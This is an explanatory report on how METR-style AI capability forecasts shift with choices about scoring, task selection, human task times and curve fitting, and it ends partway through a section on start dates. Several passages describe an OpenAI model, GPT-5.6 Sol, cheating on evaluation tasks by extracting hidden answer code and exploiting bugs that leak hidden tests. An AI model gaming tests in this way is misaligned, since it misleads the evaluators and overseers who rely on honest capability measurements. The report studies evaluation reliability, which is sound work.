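# How AI Risk Forecasts Depend on Data and Modelling Choices

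## Where choices enter an AI risk forecast

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will become able to cause a serious harm, how probable that harm is, or how much damage it would do. Governments and companies plan around such estimates, and many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to the capabilities they measure. Public debate about a forecast tends to focus on its central theory, such as whether AI capability is growing exponentially or about to level off. To get a date from the theory, analysts also have to decide which test runs count, which AI systems to include in the trend, what curve to fit and what level of capability to treat as dangerous. Two analysts who agree on the theory can arrive at dates years apart because they made these choices differently.

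### The parts of a forecast

Forecasts that start from measurements mostly follow the same steps, each building on the one before. The raw observations are records of AI systems passing or failing tasks. From these, an analyst computes a capability level for each system and plots the levels against release dates to form a trend. The forecaster then picks a threshold, a level at which something consequential becomes possible, and extends the trend to that level to get an arrival date. The last step is to estimate harm, which requires assumptions that no capability test supplies, such as who will have the system, what they will do with it and what defences will be in place.

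The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran AI models on 170 software and research tasks, fitted a trend, and extended it to the point where a model could do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month because an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given that long would be able to found companies and write large applications, and because new employees start to be useful after roughly a month. Those reasons are sensible, but someone worried about cyberattacks might choose a week instead, which would make the forecast date earlier without any change in the evidence.

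Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set itself a different kind of threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The best guess is at the threshold, and the range includes values above and below it. METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and counting only that share puts the best guess below the threshold.

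An arrival date is ambiguous too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. American factories, for example, waited two to four decades for the productivity gains of electrification. In a risk forecast, the gap between capability and effect can be much shorter, because a dangerous capability may do harm well before most people have access to it.

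### The core model and the choices around it

The core model of a forecast is its central theory, such as "capability grows exponentially with time". Forecasters also make other choices that readers rarely see.

Data preparation is everything an analyst does to the raw observations before fitting a statistical model. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than it had in any public AI model run on the same agent set-up. In one task the AI model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An analyst can score such a run as a failure or a success, or discard it. METR reported that its measurement "depends heavily on our detection and treatment of cheating attempts".

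The statistical method turns prepared data into estimates. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty term that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. Removing the term, with no change to the assumption of exponential growth, lowered the measured levels of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

The analyst also chooses the fitting data, the observations used to estimate the forecast's parameters. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the levels of 14 AI models, all of which shifted somewhat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon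 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

A specification is one complete set of these choices, including the core model. The forecasting model is the set of equations or the simulation that then produces the projection.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work unattended for two hours, and that the model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

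METR timed paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they did the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the human time for each task. When a task had no usable time, researchers estimated one. In the 2025 study, each AI model tried each task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt pass or fail.

Stage one of the method fits a curve to those passes and fails, separately for each AI model:

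success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h ÷ t)^β, so at β = 1 doubling the task's length halves the odds. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

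The fitting procedure searches for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Each task has a weight equal to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks does not dominate. Other curves fit the same runs about as well and give different horizons. A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

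Stage two puts the horizons on a timeline. It regresses log h on release date:

log h = a + b × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 ÷ b, where b is the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) for AI models released from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, the horizon rose from 2 seconds (GPT-2) to 110 minutes (OpenAI's o3). Later data suggest faster growth.

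The researchers trust this slope more than the horizon of any single AI model. If the hour-long tasks in the set happen to be easy for machines, every AI model looks better than it should, and the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that the slope and its extrapolation were the numbers that mattered, and that it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

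### From a trend to a date

Once there is a level, a doubling time and a threshold, a single formula gives the wait:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 91, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these take 1,347 days, which puts the date at the end of 2028, counting from April 2025, when METR added o3 to its chart. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is mid-2029. The difference is about what one would expect, since o3 lies above the fitted line and they extrapolate the line. Choosing to start from the newest AI model instead of the trend makes the forecast date about half a year earlier here.

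The formula also shows that errors in the measured level and in the doubling time affect the forecast date differently. If the true level is lower than the measured one by a factor of k, reaching the threshold takes log2 k more doublings, which delays the date by doubling time × log2 k, wherever the threshold is. If the level is right but each doubling takes δ days longer than estimated, the delay is δ times the number of doublings remaining, so it grows with the distance to the threshold. The following figures all start from 110 minutes.

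| Threshold, in human working time | Doublings to come | Wait at 207 days per doubling | Delay if the true level is half the measured one | Difference between doubling times of 166 and 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.1 | 440 days | 207 days | 157 days |
| 167 hours | 6.5 | 1,347 days | 207 days | 482 days |
| 2,000 hours (about a year) | 10.1 | 2,089 days | 207 days | 747 days |

If the level is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by only one doubling time. For forecasts more than about three doublings ahead, the ordinary statistical uncertainty in the growth rate matters more.

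Errors in a trend's level and slope are not always separable. If the 20% correction of March 2026 affected only the level, it would shift the forecast by about 67 days, assuming a doubling time of 207 days. But the correction mostly lowered the estimates for recent AI models, which also flattens the trend. Errors in human task times can have a similar effect. Most of METR's longer tasks had no timed human attempt, and a colleague of the METR author pointed out that consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

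### What a confidence interval leaves out

Forecasts usually come with a range, but it usually covers only part of the uncertainty, the sampling error that comes from using one set of tasks and runs rather than another like it. METR estimates this error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the data, refitting each time, and measuring how much the results vary. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. More tasks would narrow the interval.

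Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number that the forecasting model needs. Sampling error is one source, but for some parameters there is hardly any sample. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, for example, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. According to the METR author, that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

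Uncertainty about the specification is doubt about whether the forecast uses the right tasks, curve, AI models and theory. A confidence interval leaves this out because its calculation holds the specification fixed, so a forecast with a narrow interval can still change a lot under a different specification. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the one-month threshold is about two years wide. When they assume instead that progress follows the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability falls in 2027 or even late 2026, which shifts the forecast by about the width of the interval. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work, and their interval accounts for neither.

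The choice of task domain can shift a forecast by years. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If the doubling time is the same, the conversion formula turns that factor into a delay of between three and nearly four years. Testing ten times as many software tasks would narrow the interval around the software date but would not change this gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a related objection using usage data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success on real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months at one company is thin evidence about a long-run trend, but the objection is to the choice of tasks, so resampling the old tasks cannot answer it.

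Analysis choices can matter less than sampling error. When METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives for estimating the level of a single AI model, the results generally stayed inside the published intervals, largely because those intervals are wide. Which tasks were in the set affected the estimates more than how the analyst treated them.

### How often outsiders check

Rebuilding a forecast independently can show whether it depends on one team's choices, but Sarma and colleagues find that this rarely happens. Influential forecasting models typically come from a single team or person, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Two of their examples have shaped expectations for years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by comparing available computing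 power with estimates for the human brain, and Tom Davidson's takeoff model simulates AI speeding up AI research. Cotra's report drew serious criticism, but critics challenged its central assumptions rather than rerunning the calculation. By contrast, weather forecasting and macroeconomics have competing groups and decades of refinement.

The review is a synthesis rather than a systematic survey of the literature, and language models did most of the drafting under human checking, so its "rarely" is an informed judgement, not a count. METR is a partial exception because it publishes the analysis code and raw data anyone would need to refit the trend. But outside analysts cannot recompute the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found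 most informative.

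## From test runs to a capability measurement

To turn a list of passes and fails into a time horizon, an analyst has to decide what counts as a pass, how long each task is and what curve relates length to success. METR has published enough about its measurements to show how much changing one of these choices affects the result. Most changes shift a forecast date by weeks or months, but one shifts it by more than two years.

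### Scoring runs that break the rules

The two-year shift comes from the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that cheated often in METR's June 2026 test. METR (2026) classes a run as cheating if the AI model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. For instance, some of Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores.

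Reviewers can agree that a model cheated on a run and still disagree about how to score it. The table gives Sol's 50% horizon under each scoring rule. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to reach the one-month threshold of 167 working hours if it kept doubling every 207 days, the long-run pace.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
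| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 804 days |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 255 days |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published | none |

Counting from the June test, the threshold would be reached in September 2028 under METR's usual rule, or in March 2027 if the analyst discards the cheating runs. If cheating counts as success, Sol had already passed the threshold when METR tested it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below the later Claude Mythos, and 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

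METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. The highest is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements with its tasks unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. The value of 11.3 hours has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't include uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. Its upper end is 40 hours, well below the 71 hours that another defensible rule gives.

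METR's usual rule fits what a time horizon is meant to measure, because an AI model that extracts the answer from hidden source code has not done the work that the human was timed on. But the rule treats cheating as proof of inability, and the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available, so 11.3 hours may well be too low.

Counting cheating as success makes more sense to someone worried about cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting a bug is itself a dangerous skill. But if an AI model exploits a bug in the grader to "complete" a programming task that takes people ten hours, ten hours is the wrong length to use. The relevant length is the time a person would need to find that bug, which nobody has measured.

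Cheating probably does not happen at random, so discarding the runs in which it occurs can bias the estimate. If an AI model tends to cheat on tasks that it could not otherwise do, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises the estimate, even though the model is no more capable.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best default for forecasting how much useful work AI can do, but re-scoring cannot show what an AI model would have done without the shortcut. METR believes that cheating rates depend partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, so an evaluator might find out by fixing the exploitable tasks, stating the rules more clearly and testing again.

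METR still had to judge Sol's safety. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a particular AI model is dangerous, but a forecaster cannot use the conclusion as independent evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it.

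Even when no model cheats, whether a run passes depends on how it is graded. A program grades each of METR's standard tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when graders assess the result as a whole. Its November 2026 update included some tasks that need human judgement to score. One asked AI models to design new tests of AI capability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on automatically graded tasks is therefore likely to overstate how well an AI model does on work that has to satisfy a person.

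### Which tasks count

Once the runs are scored, the horizon depends on which tasks are in the set, and few of them are long. METR's first task set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading AI models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, succeeded in about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and in none of its runs on the six tasks of two to four hours. The curve fitted through both results gave a horizon of 59 minutes. Replacing one or two of the longer tasks could have changed that figure noticeably.

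The current version has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, ranging in length from one second to over 20 hours. METR points out that none is longer than 30 hours, and that tasks of similar length differ in topic and in how messy they are, so the mix of tasks at each length strongly affects the result.

There are reasons to expect some bias in METR's choice of tasks. METR mostly builds tasks that AI models cannot yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to humans and machines, but admits that selection bias is still possible. Developers also train their AI models extensively on problems that a program can grade, and METR's tasks have to be of this kind too. AI models may therefore be better at such tasks than at ordinary work of the same length.

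A related worry is that about 15% of the current tasks are public, so an AI model could have been trained on them. An analyst could reasonably exclude these tasks, and a METR note of March 2026 examines the effect of doing so. For most AI models, the 50% horizon changes by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a 40% reduction. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, that reduction delays the forecast date for every later threshold by about five months.

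Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning research tasks, all of them public. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. These jumps could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. More likely, Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. In that case the scores are genuine and leaving them out makes the measurement worse. Either way, a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of a twelve-hour horizon.

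### How long a task takes a human

Each task also needs a length, which METR sets as the geometric mean of successful human times. This involves several choices that METR could have made differently. Human times vary a lot, so the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher on average, according to METR. Top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hired. People doing the same work in their own jobs would probably be faster as well, because they would already know the code.

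METR also leaves out attempts in which the human failed, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, would instead treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. This increases the estimated task lengths, and therefore the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

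The same reanalysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Its pseudonymous author, ErnestScribbler, used AI to write almost all of the code, but the code is public, and the result is expected, because an error common to all tasks doesn't change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, the hard tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and correcting this could change the doubling time. This has not been tested, for lack of data.

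Random errors in the task lengths also bias the results. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, which METR used for some tasks, 80% are within a factor of four. A task with a recorded length of 20 hours is probably in the top group partly because errors pushed its recorded time up, so its true length is likely to be shorter. An AI model that succeeds at it gets credit for a longer task than it completed. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models, which depend most on the longest tasks.

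The effect on 80% horizons is the opposite. Some long tasks are recorded as shorter than they are. An AI model that fails at them appears unreliable at short tasks, so its estimated 80% horizon is too low.

The simpler of the two corrections METR tried caps all task lengths at eight hours, because several tasks very probably take at least that long but any longer estimate is doubtful. The cap lowers the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10–15% and affects older models less. Some horizons remain above eight hours even with the cap, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths cannot be the only reason recent horizons are high.

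The other correction is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because an analyst cannot remove the noise from the human times, they add more, measure how the horizons change, and extrapolate back to estimate the horizons without noise. METR's version has four steps.

1. Estimate how much noise the lengths already contain. On a natural-log scale, METR put the standard deviation at 0.78 for a single human attempt, 0.78 ÷ √n for the mean of n attempts, and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate.
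2. Add noise in controlled amounts. Multiply each length by a random factor whose log has λ times the variance from step one, so that λ = 1 adds as much noise as is already there. METR made 200 such data sets for each value of λ and recomputed the horizons for each. It left a group of very short tasks unchanged.
3. Fit a curve to the results, of the form: horizon with added noise ÷ observed horizon = exp(cλ). The constant c is how strongly noise inflates the horizon.
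4. Set λ to −1, which stands for subtracting the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6 with METR's usual curve, this gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published value. The implied c is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% on average. The correction raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon is small.

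The evidence supports the direction of the correction better than its size. Step four is the least certain step because it extends a relationship into a region with no data, and the simulation results also vary widely. When METR added as much noise as it thinks is already present, the 95% range of outcomes for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase. Overall, METR estimates that noise might account for about 30% of the 50% horizons of leading AI models, but it cannot rule out anything between zero and 60%.

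### Fitting the success curve

With scores and lengths settled, the analyst fits a curve of success against task length. METR's is the logistic curve described earlier, and until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure included the mistaken penalty for steep slopes. It searched for the horizon h and slope β that maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed passes and fails are under a given curve. Statisticians call the penalty a regularisation term. Because of it, a steeper curve had to fit the data considerably better to come out ahead.

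METR notes that the effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the AI model was. A strong AI model succeeds at most of the tasks, so most of its data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. If the curve fitted to those data is too flat, it falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the horizon is too high. For a weak AI model, most of the data come from tasks longer than its horizon, and the same flattening makes the horizon too low. The error therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons between early and recent AI models. METR has kept the penalty in its code for convenience but set C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

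Even without the penalty, the fitted logistic curve can be too flat because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. For a strong model on a one-minute task, a curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 gives a failure rate of 1.9%, while one with a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 gives 0.35%. Each failure on such a task is therefore more than five times as probable under the flatter curve, and a few failures can be enough to make that curve the better fit. With no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little evidence at the other end to show that the flatter curve is wrong.

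METR demonstrated this by changing every run of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, the AI model closest to the end of the task set.

METR then fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve. They included

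- a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models;
- a logistic curve with a reliability ceiling of 99.5%, so that some failures on trivial tasks are expected, as they are with humans;
- a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly;
- a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times, which treats failure at a task like a death;
- methods such as a rolling average that assume no particular shape.

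For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, depending on the curve used. Most other AI models are less affected. Compared with the standard curve, the reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Other decisions have little effect. Dropping the weights for task families or leaving out the very short tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%.

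METR compared the curves by testing them on tasks they had not been fitted to. It removed one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the AI model's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks in the same family can be so similar that results on one reveal results on another. The curve with a shared slope predicted best on both measures of error. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic curves and one of the shape-free methods did about equally well.

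So the test gives some reason to prefer the shared slope, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours before any correction for noise. The regularisation mistake pulled every slope towards zero, which has no good justification. Pulling the slopes towards their average, however, improved the predictions, and the more strongly METR did so, the more they improved. A shared slope is the extreme case, where all the slopes are the same. With so few tasks, a separate slope for each AI model seems to capture more noise than information.

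Correcting for noisy human times removes much of the disagreement between the curves, as METR's results for Opus 4.6 show.

| Curve | 50% horizon after SIMEX, all tasks | Change due to SIMEX | 50% horizon after SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min |
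| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min |

The shared-slope curve barely changes, and the others drop to about the same level. This is some evidence that noise in the lengths caused part of the original difference. The choice between all tasks and private tasks now matters more than the choice of curve.

### What an 80% horizon means

People who want to know when they can rely on an AI model often prefer the 80% horizon, but METR does not estimate it separately. METR calculates it from the same curve, as h ÷ 4^(1/β), so any error in the slope β has a large effect. With h at 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.9 gives about 2.6 hours. Slopes of this size are realistic, since METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply about 0.6 with the real data and a little over 0.9 without the failures on short tasks.

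Changing one end of a two-parameter curve also moves the other end. If an AI model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not got worse at anything. A main contributor to METR's original study, writing for METR, called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks. METR had kept the logistic curve because it is easy to understand, METR had too few tasks to estimate more parameters, and reproducing the whole analysis already takes about 300,000 fits. The data are far from sufficient to measure a horizon at 99% reliability. That would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty, because otherwise failures on faulty tasks alone could give an AI model a horizon of zero.

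"80% success" is also ambiguous, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI model. A typical 80% horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. A marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on seven out of ten one-hour tasks, and 10% of the time on the other three. One hour is within its typical horizon, because it succeeds 95% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty. But one hour is beyond its marginal horizon, because it succeeds only 69.5% of the time on a random one-hour task.

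The definitions agree at 50% if the unusually easy and unusually hard tasks balance out. They do not balance at 80%, because an easier task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. The marginal horizon is the useful one for someone who gives an AI model a task without knowing how hard it will be.

The size of the gap between the typical and marginal horizons is in dispute. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data put it at roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gap was larger, with a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute. METR's own figure was around 15 minutes, which at first sight suggests that METR had calculated the typical horizon and that the more useful marginal horizon was far lower.

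METR's researchers disagreed, and they seem to be right on this point. Their method measures a task's difficulty only by its length, so it cannot pick out the average task. It fits the curve to all runs at each length, on easy and hard tasks alike, which brings it closer to the marginal definition. The match is only approximate, because a logistic curve may not have the right shape for such a mixture.

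A second Bayesian analysis, by a statistician who works with METR, also used the marginal definition and produced 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for the leading AI models. The disagreement probably comes from the treatment of tasks whose lengths researchers estimated rather than measured. If a researcher guesses one hour for a task that takes five, AI models will do badly at it. Treating that guess as accurate makes one-hour tasks appear to vary enormously in difficulty, which makes the estimated marginal horizon very low. Treating estimated lengths separately from measured ones avoids part of this problem and seems the better choice.

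The gap affects forecast dates less than you might expect from its size. If it stays the same over time, it lowers the trend line without changing its slope. In one scenario from the first reanalysis, switching from the typical to the marginal definition moved the forecast date by about ten months.

### From human time to difficulty

All the logistic fits assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

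Their starting point is the logistic curve with a shared slope, which can be written as

log-odds of success = α − β log2 t

where α is the AI model's ability and t is the human time. They confirmed that it generally predicts better than METR's standard version, by 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced log2 t with a flexible function:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log2 t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can never fall, and it is the same for all AI models. METR had tried flexible curves without much success, probably because it fitted a separate curve for each AI model and had too little data per model.

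A second version, which they call Model 2, goes further and gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log2 t) + an effect of the task's family + an effect of the task itself

This comes from item-response theory, a statistical approach to analysing exams that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons are marginal, meaning that they calculate the chance of success at a given task length by averaging over all the difficulties that tasks of that length might have.

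Model 2 also gives less weight to repeated runs on the same task, because they tend to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails, but in METR's data 83% are. Eight attempts by one AI model at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

The main finding is that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

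To check whether the more flexible curve was only fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their versions scored better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too uncertain to establish on its own. The three curves almost coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch is not a reason to revise the current level.

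It does affect what the chart measures. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled Model 2's abilities to fit METR's chart, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's fit uses an AI model's results on every task, and most tasks are outside the flat stretch, so it estimates general ability well but converts that ability into human time less accurately. On this reading, METR's chart is a sound record of growing ability on software tasks, but its axis is only roughly in hours. The analysis does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

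A forecast to the one-month threshold depends on the conversion holding well beyond 30 hours, where there are no data. If f is flat between 30 and 167 hours, a small gain in ability would take an AI model across that range much sooner than the doubling formula indicates. If f is steep there, it would take longer. Checks on the existing tasks cannot determine which is the case. Nguyen and Fithian also treat METR's human times as correct, so some of the variation in difficulty they find may be error in those times.

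### Are the tasks more important than the analysis?

The results for Opus 4.6 support METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis. Choosing different tasks often changes a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, leaving out 34 public tasks lowered the horizon by 40%, slightly more than any reasonable change of curve did.

Most of the changes METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models. Most of the resulting estimates stay inside METR's wide intervals, but this gives limited reassurance because those intervals describe random error, which is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. The changes can also add up. Using only private tasks and applying the SIMEX correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, which amounts to a delay of about eight months if horizons double every 207 days.

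METR's list, however, left out accounting for failed human attempts, which would have required too much rebuilding for that note. ErnestScribbler later found that this change raises horizons by 28–47%. If this effect and the SIMEX correction multiplied, which nobody has tested, the result for Opus 4.6 on all tasks would be only 6–18% below the published value. The finding that most alternatives lower the horizon therefore partly reflects which alternatives METR had time to try.

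Several of these changes affect recent AI models much more than older ones, so they alter the growth rate as well as the level, which is the more serious problem for a forecaster. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. If a correction cuts the newest AI model's horizon by 36% and leaves that of a model released a year earlier unchanged, that year contains about 2.4 doublings instead of 3, and the doubling time becomes 5.1 months. Over the whole period since 2019, which has more than 14 doublings, the same correction removes only about 4% of them. The long-run doubling time can therefore be robust, as ErnestScribbler found, even though a forecast based on the last year or so is not.

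METR's conclusion also predates the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered curves, task lengths and task selection, but not how to score cheating. For Sol, that choice alone moved the estimate far outside the interval, so an analyst cannot assume that analysis choices are minor for AI models that cheat often.

These difficulties have grown as AI models' horizons have approached the length of the longest tasks in the set. In METR's original study, adding random noise to the human times made little difference to the results. A year later, the same kind of noise might account for a third of the best AI model's horizon. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds some. But few people will spend weeks on a timed attempt, so the lengths of such tasks tend to be estimates, and METR's estimates are noisier than its measurements.

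## Choosing which data the trend is fitted to

Before fitting the trend line, the analyst has to decide how far back the data should go, which AI models to include and which tasks to measure their horizons on. More data make the estimated growth rate more precise, but some of the extra data may describe conditions that no longer hold. In METR's data, changing only the start date can move a forecast by almost a year and a half.

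### When the series starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, gives a doubling time for each of three start dates. The table uses these doubling times to project when the horizon reaches 167 working hours. The projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes in that revision. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 4.97 doublings.

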